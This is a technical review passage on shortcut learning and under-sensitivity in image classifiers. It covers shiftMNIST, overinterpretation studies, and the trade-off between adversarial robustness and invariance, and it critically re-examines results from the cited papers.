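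A small change in the data can determine whether a network learns a second cue. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes a two-layer ReLU network that learns to separate two classes of points in a plane. The network uses both coordinates when no straight line separates the classes, but only the horizontal coordinate when the points are shifted slightly so that a straight line can separate them.

### Planted cues in shiftMNIST

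To test the theory, Jacobsen and colleagues created shiftMNIST, a set of handwritten digits with an added cue that predicts the label perfectly. In one version, the position of a single pixel at the left border reveals the digit. In the other, each digit has its own type of background texture. In the test images, they removed the pixel or paired digits with textures at random. The table gives the percentage of test digits that each network got wrong.

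| Network and loss | With pixel code | Pixel code removed | With matching textures | Textures shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, cross-entropy | 0.0 | 73.8 | 0.0 | 87.8 |
| Invertible network, cross-entropy | 0.0 | 57.1 | 0.2 | 73.7 |
| Invertible network, independence cross-entropy | 0.0 | 34.7 | 0.5 | 60.0 |

The ResNet does barely better than chance once the textures no longer match, since random guessing would be wrong 90% of the time. On plain digits, the same invertible architecture gets only 0.39% wrong.

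Removing the pixel code doesn't put a misleading cue in its place, so the 73.8% error suggests that the ResNet had learned to rely very little on the digits' shapes. The texture result could mean that the network used only the texture, or that it responded to both texture and shape but always gave the texture more weight. Either would produce an error of about 90%.

### Independence cross-entropy

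The loss in the table's last row, independence cross-entropy, adds a second classifier that tries to predict the label from the nuisance variables. Training works as follows:

1. The invertible network turns a picture into logits and nuisance variables.
2. Ordinary cross-entropy trains the logits to predict the label.
3. The second classifier learns to predict the label from the nuisance variables.
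4. The main network's weights change so that the second classifier does worse, while the logits still predict the label.

If θ stands for the main network's weights and φ for the second classifier's, the objective is

min over θ, max over φ: −log p_θ(y | z_s) + log q_φ(y | z_n)

The second term is highest when the second classifier is confident and right, so training φ raises it and training θ lowers it. An ordinary network could lower it by discarding information, but an invertible network cannot, so it has to rearrange the information until the nuisance variables no longer reveal the label. Jacobsen and colleagues also add a maximum-likelihood term, which stabilises training and encourages the logits and nuisance variables to be independent.

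On the same invertible network, the new loss cut the error from 57.1% to 34.7% without the pixel code and from 73.7% to 60.0% with shuffled textures. The paper's headline improvements are larger, at about 38 and 28 percentage points, because they compare the invertible network trained with the new loss to a ResNet trained with the old one. The change of architecture alone accounts for 16.7 and 14.1 points, and the new loss for 22.4 and 13.7. The effect of the loss is substantial, but the network still misclassifies more than a third of the digits when one pixel is removed.

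### What the theorem assumes

A theorem in the same paper gives conditions under which the logits keep all the available information when the pictures change, for example when the pixel code disappears. It has three assumptions:

- On the training pictures, the nuisance variables carry no information about the label.
- On the altered pictures, they still carry none.
- On the altered pictures, the logits are no more informative in combination with the nuisance variables than on their own.

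The proof splits the information about the label in an altered picture into I(y; z_n) + I(y; z_s | z_n). The second assumption makes the first term zero, and the third limits the other term to at most I(y; z_s). The logits therefore carry all the information about the label that remains in the altered picture. The proof does not support the theorem as printed, which is that the logits carry as much of this information as the training pictures did. If the alteration also erased the digit, no network could recover it.

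The second assumption does most of the work, and the loss cannot guarantee it. Call the background a and the animal b, and suppose an invertible network computes

z_s = a, z_n = b − a

In the training pictures a and b are always equal, so the logit gives the label and the nuisance variable is always 0. This meets both aims of the loss, even though the logit depends only on the background. If the background is blank (a = 0), the logit is 0 and the nuisance variable equals b, so only the nuisance variable, which the classifier does not use, contains information about the label. A network with z_s = a + b and z_n = a − b meets the aims equally well, and its logit still gives the right answer without the background. The loss does not require a network to use both cues. On shiftMNIST, a network could read the digit's identity from the pixel code and use it to remove class information from the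 rest of the picture, leaving only handwriting style in the nuisance variables.

The first assumption also held only roughly. After training on plain digits with the new loss, a classifier that used only the nuisance variables got 27.7% of the test digits wrong, compared with 0.34% after ordinary training. Jacobsen and colleagues conclude that they removed most of the label information. But by Fano's inequality, which relates error rates to information, the nuisance variables must still have carried at least 1.6 of the 3.32 bits. The main classifier remained accurate, with an error of 0.38% under the new loss.

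### Applying the idea to ImageNet

Jeong, Yu and colleagues (2023) apply a modified form of the idea to ImageNet in *Enhancing Multiple Reliability Measures via Nuisance-extended Information Bottleneck*. They describe the earlier work as limited to problems about the size of MNIST. They replace the invertible network with an autoencoder, which compresses a picture into a part for the label and a nuisance part. The two parts together must be enough to reconstruct the picture, and a second classifier again tries to predict the label from the nuisance part.

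The gains were modest. A small vision transformer's error rate stayed at 25.1% on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but fell from 70.3% to 67.1% on artistic renditions of ImageNet objects and from 80.3% to 77.7% on sketches. Its accuracy on pictures of objects with random backgrounds rose from 77.8% to 80.5%. A larger transformer improved by similar or slightly smaller amounts. These tests measure accuracy on unusual pictures, so they don't show whether someone could still make the network give a terrier photograph the same logits as a goose photograph.

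### High confidence from a few pixels

Researchers planted a cue in ShiftMNIST. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) looked for cues that standard datasets already contain. They say a classifier overinterprets an image when it finds strong evidence for a class in regions with no features that people would consider meaningful.

One method erases as much of a picture as possible while keeping the classifier's confidence high. For CIFAR-10, it tries masking each remaining pixel in turn by replacing it with the dataset's average pixel value. It permanently masks the pixel whose loss lowers the confidence least, then repeats the process until every pixel is masked. Finally, it restores pixels in reverse order until the confidence reaches 0.99. The restored pixels are called a sufficient input subset because they are enough for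 a confident prediction on their own.

For an ImageNet picture of 299 by 299 pixels, this procedure would need about four billion runs of the network. Carter and colleagues therefore used the gradient to rank all remaining pixels at once and masked 100 at a time. They also lowered the required confidence to 0.9.

On CIFAR-10, the average sufficient subset contained between 2.2% and 2.5% of the image for the three networks tested, or about 25 of 1,024 pixels. On ImageNet, Inception v3 needed 9.1% on average, ranging from 1.1% for bearskin hats to 40% for English foxhounds. For a pizza, the subset was mostly the edge of the plate and the table. For a giant panda it included bamboo, and for a traffic light it consisted of sky.

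Four people tried to name the object in 100 CIFAR-10 pictures from which the method had removed most of the pixels. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

| Share of pixels left | Correct answers by people |
|---|---|
| 5% | 19.2% |
| 30% | 40.0% |
| 50% | 68.2% |

People classify about 94% of the complete pictures correctly. The networks were almost as accurate on the 5% subsets as on the complete pictures, and slightly more confident on the subsets.

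Nearly all of the goose can therefore disappear without lowering the confidence in "goose". Unlike a fooling image or a blind-spot image, the remaining picture contains no added pattern. But the method searches for pixels that suit one network. Choosing 51 of 1,024 pixels is equivalent to about 290 yes-or-no decisions, so the search has a lot of freedom to exploit that network's quirks. On pixel subsets selected using one ResNet-18, that network was 94.8% accurate, but a second ResNet-18 that differed only in its random starting weights was 25.8% accurate.

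### Do the remaining pixels predict the label?

Carter and colleagues argue that the subsets contain real statistical patterns. To support this, they trained new networks on only the selected pixels of the training pictures and tested them on the selected pixels of the test pictures. The table gives the accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Complete pictures | Selected 5% of pixels | Random 5% of pixels |
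|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 50.3% |
| ResNet-18 | 95.2% | 95.0% | 51.3% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 92.6% | 53.7% |

This evidence may be weaker than it looks, because the choice of pixels can itself reveal the label. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) warns that a network retrained on masked pictures may infer the class from the mask's shape alone. Carter and colleagues selected the pixels that best supported the first network's prediction, in both the training and test pictures, so the mask's shape could have revealed that prediction to the retrained network.

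Results with mixed architectures suggest that the selection of pixels revealed the answer of the network that made it. A ResNet-20 reached 92.5% accuracy when trained on complete pictures, but 94.9% when trained on pixels selected by a ResNet-18. A ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 95.2% to 92.5% when it was trained on pixels selected by a ResNet-20. In both cases, the new network was about as accurate as the one that had selected the pixels. Erasing 95% of a picture should not make it easier to classify unless the selection reveals the other network's answer.

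Random pixels avoid this problem because a random mask contains no information about the class. They gave about 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10, five times the chance level. On ImageNet, an Inception v3 trained on a random 10% of pixels reached 64.5% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for selected pixels and 77.2% for full images. The correct class was among the network's top five guesses slightly more often with random pixels (85.4%) than with selected ones (83.7%).

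A small share of the pixels therefore carries a lot of information about the label, but that information need not be spurious. A random tenth of an Inception-sized picture is about 8,900 pixels, roughly as many as in a complete 94 by 94 picture. People might well recognise the object from them, though Carter and colleagues tested people only on CIFAR-10.

The evidence about where the important pixels lie is also mixed. On ImageNet, the subsets clustered along the image borders, which Carter and colleagues take as a sign that Inception v3 relies on backgrounds. But their gradient-based method also favoured the edges on CIFAR-10, where the slower method mostly did not. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (Kelly, Chanchal and Blake, 2025) used a different search on 15 ImageNet models and required only that the top label stay the same. Earlier work found that the pixels this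 search selects nearly always overlap the object.

The average subset size in their study ranged from 5% of the image for one of the largest ConvNeXt models to 25% for an Inception model. Wrong predictions needed more pixels than correct ones, whereas Carter and colleagues found the reverse on CIFAR-10. Small sufficient subsets seem to be a general property of these classifiers, but where they lie in the image and how their size relates to errors may depend on the search method and the condition a subset must meet.

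### Shortcuts in recent vision models

A shortcut feature is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the network is meant to learn. A network that relies on one can be over-sensitive to changes in the shortcut and under-sensitive to changes in the relevant content.

In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) ran what amounts to a large-scale version of shiftMNIST with a cue that people can hardly see. They assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 JPEG compression settings. They compressed each training picture with its class's setting with probability p, and otherwise with a random setting. As p rose, ResNet-50 became less accurate on the original test pictures and more accurate on test pictures with the same link between class and compression. Its features also contained more information about other image processing and about the camera, including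 the aperture.

Weak links between class and JPEG setting did little harm to accuracy, and the natural link in ImageNet is weak. On a scale from 0 to 1, it is 0.047 in the standard dataset, while the planted links went up to nearly 1. It is 0.067 in a larger version with about 21,000 classes, and networks trained on that version were more sensitive to compression. The two datasets also differ in other ways, so this comparison is less informative than the results from the planted links.

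Networks can also use camera settings as a shortcut for recognising content. In a large collection of captioned web pictures, football photographs tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. When Stojnić and colleagues selected training pictures so that camera settings and topics were more closely linked, networks trained with CLIP's method became more sensitive to the camera and worse at recognising content. For networks trained on ordinary ImageNet labels, combining blurring, colour changes and conversion to grey during training greatly reduced sensitivity to both compression and camera.

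Current architectures still use visible shortcuts. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) traces a transformer's "freight car" prediction to parts of the object and, to a considerable extent, to graffiti. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) identifies ImageNet classes for which several models rely strongly on incidental features in many pictures. In *Evaluating Contextual Bias in CNN Image Classification* (2026), convolutional networks trained on farming pictures classify patches that show mostly background better than chance in six of eight datasets.

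Reliance on texture, a widely cited shortcut, may be less general than researchers believed. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) measures how much accuracy falls when one type of feature is suppressed, and finds that ImageNet networks depend mainly on local shape. Networks for satellite images depend strongly on texture, while those for medical images rely more evenly on the different types of feature. These differences suggest that the training task matters more than any fixed bias in the architecture.

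### Is the objective or the dataset at fault?

The networks in these experiments arguably did exactly what they were trained to do. In shiftMNIST, either the digit's shape or the planted cue is enough to classify every training image, so no learning method can tell from the data alone which of the two the researchers intend it to use. When a 7 appears on the texture of the 3s, the training data provide no basis for preferring the shape. An error of 60% on shuffled textures is therefore not surprising, even for a network that uses both cues.

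The argument fails when the training data do distinguish the two rules. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studies a case where the true cue is always right and the shortcut is right 90% of the time. In each input of 300 numbers, one is the true cue (1 or −1), one is the shortcut (10 or −10) and the rest are random noise. A linear classifier trained on 1,000 examples got all of them right, but its accuracy was below 40%, worse than guessing, on test data where the shortcut was right only 10% of the time.

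This happens because gradient descent on cross-entropy approaches the max-margin solution when a linear classifier can fit the data perfectly. That solution has the smallest weights that still give every example a score of at least 1 in favour of the correct class. Because the shortcut's values are ten times as large, a weight of 0.1 on the shortcut changes the score as much as a weight of 1 on the true cue. On the roughly 100 examples where the shortcut is wrong, the classifier reaches the required score by fitting their noise. Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin solution depends more on the shortcut than on the true cue if the shortcut is large enough, there are enough noise dimensions, and the shortcut fails on fewer than a tenth of the examples.

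One remedy is a family of losses that penalise scores above a set level as well as low scores, which pushes all examples towards the same score. In the linear problem, only the true cue can give every example the same score when there are more examples than dimensions. These losses reduced reliance on shortcuts in several image and language tasks. But they probably would not solve shiftMNIST, because a planted cue that is always right can also give every example the same score.

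*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguishes how well a feature predicts the label from how easily a network can extract it, and finds that networks can favor an easily extracted feature over a more predictive one. On realistic images, common vision networks relied on incidental features more than the statistics of the data would justify.

Changing the training objective can also help, even with the same data. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) trained classifiers that learn how probable a picture is for each class and choose the class that makes it most probable. Such a model has to account for the whole picture, so it cannot stop learning after finding one cue. On Waterbirds, where the type of bird is correlated with the background, they compared it with a standard classifier, training both from random weights on the same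 pictures. On the worst-performing combination of bird and background, the generative classifier's accuracy was 79.4%, compared with 32.2% for the standard one. In a simplified problem, however, the generative classifier did worse than the standard one when the true cue was noisy.

Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*, found the opposite on pictures with altered backgrounds. A classifier built from the image generator Stable Diffusion 2 lost far more accuracy than a CLIP model with the same text encoder. They used a pretrained generator and 20 ImageNet classes, whereas Li, Kumar and Pathak trained a new model for each dataset. A generative model has to account for the whole picture, including the background, which often covers more pixels than the object, so a generative objective does not guarantee that the object will determine the classification.

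Each explanation is therefore right for some data. If the cues never disagree in training, the dataset can't show which one is the true cue, and a new loss can only change which arbitrary rule the network learns. If they disagree in even a minority of images, the true cue predicts the labels better, and a network that still follows the shortcut does so because of its objective and the way gradient descent minimises it. ImageNet probably contains both situations, since some classes appear in varied surroundings and others nearly always in the same one.

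Shortcuts explain less about the goose and the terrier, because ResNet-50 distinguishes the unaltered photographs with near-total confidence and so uses some of the differences between the animals. A network that uses only a few of those differences may be easier to fool with a faint pattern, but none of these experiments tested whether removing its shortcuts would make blind-spot images harder to find.

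## How adversarial training affects under-sensitivity

Ordinary training lowers the loss on the training pictures themselves. Adversarial training, the standard defence against over-sensitivity, lowers the highest loss within a fixed distance ε of each picture:

min over θ of the average, over training pictures (x, y), of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(x + δ, y) ]

A network that does well on the adversarial training objective gives the same label to every picture within ε of a typical training picture. This is desirable if all those pictures show the same kind of object. If one of them shows something else, the objective rewards the network for misclassifying it.

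### When distance and human judgement disagree

Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the oracle if every picture is closer to all pictures of its own class than to any picture of another class. For any x, x₁ and x₂ with O(x₁) = O(x) and O(x₂) ≠ O(x), this means

dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂)

Pixel distance is a poor measure of how much an image's content has changed. Replacing the goldfinch with a pineapple changed the image by an ℓ2 distance of 19. Brightening every value of a 224 by 224 image by 0.1 changes it by 39, yet the image still shows a goldfinch.

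Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change to x that makes people see another class. If the distance is misaligned at x, some picture x₁ of the same class is at least that far from x. A training radius below ε*(x) includes no pictures of another class, but it also leaves out x₁, so the network may misclassify x₁ (over-sensitivity). If the radius is above ε*(x), it includes a picture of another class, and a network that meets the training goal must give that picture x's label (under-sensitivity). For the goldfinch, a radius large enough to cover the brighter picture also covers the pineapple.

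A radius above ε*(x) forces an error. A smaller radius only permits the error, and other methods, such as varying the brightness of the training images, might prevent it. The argument therefore shows that this objective cannot guarantee both kinds of robustness, but some network might still have both.

Tramèr and colleagues also prove that building an aligned distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier. An aligned distance always puts a picture closer to pictures of its own class than to pictures of other classes, so one can classify every new picture correctly by keeping one example per class and using the label of the nearest example. Conversely, a perfect classifier f yields an aligned distance, which is 0 if f(x) = f(x′) and 1 otherwise.

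The lemma rules out finding the perfect distance first and then using it to train a classifier, because the distance would already contain the classifier. But alignment is a very strict standard, requiring every goose picture to be closer to every other goose picture than to any picture of something else. Adversarial training needs only that the region around each training picture contain no picture of another class, so an imperfect distance could still be much better than ℓ2.

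### Small changes that turn one digit into another

Tramèr and colleagues tested whether existing defences had made networks too insensitive to image changes. They used MNIST, the only dataset on which networks then resisted large perturbations, and looked for small changes that would make people see a different digit. They did not use the networks under test to find these changes.

One attack limits the number of changed pixels, known as the ℓ0 distance. For a test digit such as an 8, it works as follows:

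1. Take every training digit with a different label, in many versions rotated by up to 20 degrees, shifted by up to 6 pixels, sheared or resized.
2. Keep the version that differs from the 8 in the fewest pixels, for example a 3.
3. Mark the pixels where the two differ by more than half the brightness range, and group them into clusters.
4. Apply different combinations of clusters to the 8, and use a generative model of digits to select a convincing 3.

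The last two steps halve the number of changed pixels on average. The successful pictures differ from their originals in an average of 25.9 of their 784 pixels.

A second attack limits the ℓ∞ distance, so no pixel changes by more than 0.3 or 0.4. Within that limit, it blends the test digit with an aligned training digit of a chosen class. For example, it blends a 1 with a 7 or a 4. One of the researchers also altered 50 test digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the limits.

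Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unaltered. They agreed unanimously on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits in the study. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the altered digit gave it the same new label.

| Attack | Pictures with a new label |
|---|---|
| ℓ0, automated | 55% |
| ℓ∞ 0.3, automated | 21% |
| ℓ∞ 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞ 0.4, automated | 37% |
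| ℓ∞ 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The ℓ0 figure may be slightly too high. For 100 pictures, the paper reports 55 with a new label, 34 with the old label and 18 without a consensus, which adds up to 107. In the 2019 forerunner of this study, Jacobsen and colleagues give 48 instead of 55, which makes the total 100. The 55 may include pictures where the new label got the most votes but not a consensus.

### How often networks agreed with people

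The next table covers only the pictures that people gave a new label. It shows how often each network returned that label, next to its accuracy under an ordinary attack that changes up to 25 pixels.

| Network | Accuracy under ordinary ℓ0 attack | Agreement, ℓ0 pictures | Agreement, ℓ∞ 0.3 | Agreement, ℓ∞ 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet-18 | 0% | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ∞ | 0% | 56% | 0% | 16% |
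| Adversarially trained, ℓ2 | 40% | 27% | 5% | 19% |
| ABS | 43% | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| ℓ0 Sparse | 45% | 38% | 19% | 27% |
| Binary-ABS | 63% | 47% | 0% | 8% |

ABS, Binary-ABS and ℓ0 Sparse are defences that do not use adversarial training. All five defended networks matched people's labels less often than the undefended one on every set of pictures. But agreement did not always fall as resistance to attack rose. Binary-ABS resists the ordinary ℓ0 attack best, yet it matched people's labels on the ℓ0 pictures more often than two less resistant networks did. The samples are also small, with only 21 pictures for ℓ∞ 0.3.

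The comparison also depends on which undefended network is the baseline. Jacobsen and colleagues had reported the same ℓ0 figures for all five defended networks, but only 54% for their own undefended network. Compared with that baseline, two of the five defences would look slightly better than no defence.

Tramèr and colleagues avoided this problem with a more controlled experiment. They trained one architecture with ℓ∞ radii from 0 to 0.4 and found that agreement with people fell as the radius grew. Even a radius of 0.1 made the network more under-sensitive than one trained without a defence. The under-sensitivity also extended to larger image changes than the protection did. A network trained at 0.2 was only 6% accurate under an ordinary attack of size 0.3, yet it did worse than an undefended network on images where a change of that size had altered the correct label.

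### A guarantee that people would reject

Some defences come with a mathematical proof. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues published a network that, for 87% of the MNIST test digits, provably returns the digit's label for every image within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.4.

Tramèr and colleagues ran this network on all 100 of their automatically generated pictures at that distance, including those that people still gave the original label. The network returned the original label for 96% of them and agreed with people on 63% (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the 50 handmade pictures, it agreed with people on 12%, about the same as random guessing.

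The proof is correct, and these results follow almost inevitably from it. A network that never changes its label agrees with people only when they keep theirs too. People gave new labels to 37% of the automated pictures and 88% of the handmade ones, so such a network would agree with them on 63% and 12%.

A stronger guarantee would make the network more under-sensitive. If the handmade pictures are typical, at least 88% of test digits have a picture of another digit within a distance of 0.4. For at least 87% of test digits, the network's label provably stays the same within that distance. Both are therefore true of at least 75% of test digits (87 + 88 − 100), and the network must mislabel at least one picture near each of these. If the guarantee covered every test digit, this minimum would rise to 88%.

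### Overly robust features

These networks classify ordinary test digits well despite their insensitivity. One reason is that nearly all MNIST pixels are close to black or white. Jacobsen and colleagues describe a classifier that first rounds each pixel to 0 or 1. Changing the pixels of a purely black-and-white digit by less than 0.5 doesn't affect the rounded image, so the classifier is robust to all such changes. Its output also stays the same when a grey stroke of brightness 0.4 turns a 1 into a 4.

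Black-and-white digits also allow a large training radius. Two such digits that differ in even one pixel are an ℓ∞ distance of 1 apart. The regions of radius 0.4 around them do not overlap, so a network can satisfy the training objective for all training digits at once.

That explains how a network can fit the training digits, but not why it also works on new ones. It can do so only if the data contain what Tramèr and colleagues call overly robust features, which predict the label in the dataset and survive larger changes than the true label does. Their example is the number of pixels brighter than one half. This number should be of very little use for telling whether a handwritten digit is an 8, but within MNIST it is fairly predictive, and it withstands changes of up to 0.4 per pixel.

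They also give a toy model in which adversarial training favours such a feature. Each input has a hidden class z, which is 1 or −1, and consists of d + 2 numbers:

- x₁ = z/2, and the true label is the sign of x₁;
- x₂ = z with probability (1 + 1/k)/2, and −z otherwise;
- each of the remaining d numbers is random, with a mean of z/√d and a variance of k.

In the real world, k is large. When k = 100, x₂ matches the class 50.5% of the time, barely better than chance. Datasets tend to leave out unusual examples, which corresponds in the model to lowering k to 1 + α, where α is small. When α = 0.1, x₂ matches the class 95.5% of the time.

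A classifier that returns the sign of x₂ is about 95% accurate on that dataset. Since x₂ is always 1 or −1, no change of up to 0.99 can reverse its sign, so the classifier is just as accurate under attacks of that size. But the true label flips when x₁ changes by more than 0.5. For an input with x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 1, lowering x₁ by 0.6 changes the true label from 1 to −1, and the classifier still returns 1. An attacker can do this to any input the classifier gets right.

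Adversarial training with a radius of 0.99 nevertheless favors this classifier over one that returns the sign of x₁. The latter classifies every possible input correctly, but its accuracy under the training objective is zero because its output correctly changes when x₁ changes sign.

The paper also argues that ordinary training on this data produces an over-sensitive classifier, which spreads its weight over the d noisy numbers. The model as defined does not support this, because x₁ reveals z exactly. The other numbers add no information, so the most accurate classifier can ignore them. The argument would hold only if x₁ were sometimes wrong or hard to learn, and the paper suggests a hard-to-learn x₁ as an alternative in a footnote.

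At a radius of 0.4, no attack can reverse the sign of x₁, so the correct classifier is also the best one under the training objective. A well-chosen radius therefore avoids both failures in the toy model, where the true label flips at the same distance for every input. Among digits, however, Jacobsen and colleagues found that some pairs are easier to turn into each other than others, and they doubt that one radius can suit a whole dataset. The toy model also does not explain why a radius of only 0.1 did harm on MNIST.

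### Attempts to train against both failures

If the label should not depend on x₂, one remedy is to randomise x₂ during training, so that only x₁ predicts the label. Tramèr and colleagues tried something similar on MNIST, with an adversary that rotates and shifts each digit before adding its perturbation. As they expected, training a network to withstand this combined attack became harder as the perturbation radius grew, because they were now training it to give the original label to some pictures in which people see another digit. The resulting networks agreed with people more often than those trained without rotations and shifts, but at large radii they still agreed less often than an undefended network did.

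A more direct approach is to train on label-changing pictures. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues made 500 of these using Tramèr and colleagues' algorithm and asked ten people to label them (*On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, 2023). They tested each network on ordinary adversarial examples with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3 and on 100 handmade label-changing pictures.

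| Training | Unaltered digits | Ordinary adversarial examples | Label-changing pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial, then label-changing pictures | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Both kinds of picture together | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

The first two rows confirm the trade-off on a single architecture. Training on the two kinds of picture one after the other undid much of the earlier protection. Compared with adversarial training alone, training on both together scored 13 points higher on label-changing pictures and 10 points lower on ordinary adversarial examples. Each test used 100 pictures, so these differences are only about twice their standard error. By these figures, the combined training has the best overall accuracy if ordinary adversarial examples are about 10% to 57% of the attacks. No method matched the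 undefended network on label-changing pictures.

This kind of training also seems to need human labels, which are expensive to collect for larger datasets. When Rauter and colleagues retrained the ordinary network with the algorithm's labels instead, its accuracy on unaltered digits fell to 7.9%.

In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and Sriramanan (2022) studied adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 16/255, where some perturbations change what people see. Their training method tries to align the network's predictions with an oracle's, and it outperformed existing defences both at this radius and at the usual 8/255.

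### Evidence that points the other way

In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) found that adversarial training makes it harder to find different pictures with the same internal representation. It should be easier if the training simply made networks less sensitive. They compared ordinary and adversarially trained ResNet-50s, mostly on nine broad groups of ImageNet classes. They used gradient descent to alter one photograph so that its activations in the penultimate layer would match those of another.

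When a photograph was altered to match another picture's activations in an ordinary network, it still looked like the original photograph, as in earlier matching experiments. When the network was adversarially trained, the altered photograph came to resemble the picture whose activations it was matching. This also worked from different starting pictures and for classes outside the training data.

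The researchers then limited how much the image could change. The ordinary network's activations came close to the target within a small limit, but the adversarially trained network's did so only when the limit was much larger than the training radius. Constancy within that radius therefore cannot fully explain the difference.

Tramèr and colleagues describe this as a result about logits, but the experiment matched penultimate activations, which is a stricter condition. With nine classes, ResNet-50's 2,048 penultimate activations can change in at least 2,039 independent directions without changing any logit, so two images could have the same logits but quite different activations. The experiment does not measure how often that happens.

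Salvatore and colleagues also found less under-sensitivity in more adversarially robust networks. Among their 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the participation ratio of accepted noise fell from about 3,060 for a network with no robust accuracy to about 250 for the most robust ones. Robust accuracy here means accuracy under the strongest available attacks with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. The decline was very uneven. A network with 43% robust accuracy still had ratios between about 1,400 and 3,000, depending on the class. At 71%, the ratios for dogs and deer were 133 and 80, and some accepted pictures were recognisable animals. More robust networks also had lower ratios on ImageNet.

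### What each experiment measures

These findings seem to conflict with the results on digits and on the triangles, where an adversarially trained ResNet-50 kept its confidence over a larger area. But the experiments differ in several ways.

| Experiment | Size of change | What stays the same | Search starts from | Effect of adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-changing digits | Limited | Label | Digits | Less agreement with people |
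| Triangles between pictures | Unlimited | Confidence, relative to the source's | Photographs | Larger area for ResNet-50, smaller for DeiT-S |
| Accepted noise | Unlimited | Confidence above a fixed threshold | Noise | Fewer dimensions |
| Matched representations | Limited or unlimited | Penultimate activations | Photographs or noise | Picture resembles its target |
| Metamers | Unlimited | Activations at one stage | Noise | Easier for people to recognise |

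The effect of adversarial training depends mainly on whether the search can add a faint pattern tailored to the network. In ordinary networks, searches for accepted noise, matched representations and metamers all exploit such patterns. Adversarial training makes networks much less responsive to faint patterns, so these searches have to change the picture visibly. The label-changing digits contain no such pattern. They test whether a network responds to a small but meaningful change, and adversarial training suppresses that response too.

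The rounding classifier shows how one network can do well on metamers and badly on label-changing digits. It rounds many different pictures to the same 1. In a random picture from this set, the stroke's pixels average 0.75 in brightness and the background's average 0.25, so people would almost always see a 1. But the set also contains a 1 with grey strokes that turn it into a 4. A metamer search may find a typical picture from the set, while the attacks on digits search for the worst one.

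A network might also produce clearly different activations for a 3 and an altered 3 that people read as a 5, yet label both "3". Tramèr and colleagues accept this and say that their argument implies nothing about a network's feature layers.

Confidence thresholds account for some of the remaining disagreement. On correctly classified CIFAR-10 photographs, ordinary networks often have a confidence of at least 0.95, while adversarially trained ones typically have between 0.6 and 0.7. The threshold of 0.9 that Salvatore and colleagues used is therefore low for ordinary networks but high for adversarially trained ones. If the other nine classes have equal logits, a confidence of 0.9 requires a lead of 4.4 in the logits. Halving all of a network's logits would leave its labels unchanged but shrink the accepted set, because a picture would then need an original lead of 8.8, or an original confidence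 of 0.9986, to pass. This effect probably accounts for only part of the drop in dimension, because rescaling the logits would not turn accepted noise into recognisable animals.

Balasubramanian and colleagues measured confidence across the triangles relative to confidence on the source image. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 was less confident on the source, so the same relative cutoff meant a lower absolute confidence for that network. At a nearly equal absolute threshold of 0.88 or 0.89, 49% of the triangle qualified for the adversarially trained network and 51% for the normal one. At 0.68 or 0.69, the shares were 85% and 54%. The adversarially trained network therefore had a larger area of moderate confidence, which is still enough to determine the predicted label, but not a larger area of very high confidence.

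The starting points also matter, because a triangle consists of blends of photographs, whereas the search for accepted pictures begins with noise. For the most robust networks, the average squared distance from the noise to an accepted picture was about 600, more than the 512 between two random pictures. A "goose" region can be far from noise and still cover most of the blends between a goose photograph and its blind-spot images.

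Most of the findings are therefore compatible. Adversarial training can make the typical pictures that a network treats as equivalent look more natural, while also making the network fail to respond to small changes that matter. The evidence does not show that adversarial training increases or decreases under-sensitivity in general. The DeiT-S triangles count against a general increase, and the lower participation ratios do not show a general decrease because they describe only pictures that start as noise and pass a high threshold.

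### From digits to photographs

The misalignment argument applies to any image, but the damage depends on the radius. The MNIST networks used radii of up to 0.4. The usual ℓ∞ radius for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 (about 0.03), about a thirteenth of that. The adversarially trained ImageNet networks in the triangle experiments used 4/255.

Tramèr and colleagues point out that a small ℓ2 change can hide a small object in a photograph. At the radii currently used, the object would have to be very small. In their main experiments, Tausani and colleagues used a ResNet-50 adversarially trained with an ℓ2 radius of 3. Changing n values by 0.5 each has an ℓ2 size of 0.5√n, so this radius allows such a change to only 36 values, or all three color values of 12 pixels. The distance between the pineapple and the goldfinch is more than six times this radius.

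ℓ∞ changes can affect the whole picture at once, so they become a problem sooner. Tramèr and colleagues cite studies in which a change of 16/255 gave a cat the appearance of a shower curtain print, 25/255 reliably misled people on CIFAR-10, and 32/255 was enough to move a picture from one CIFAR-10 class towards another. Some defences had already aimed for robustness at 32/255. In 2020 the researchers expected the trade-off to appear on natural images once networks became robust enough.

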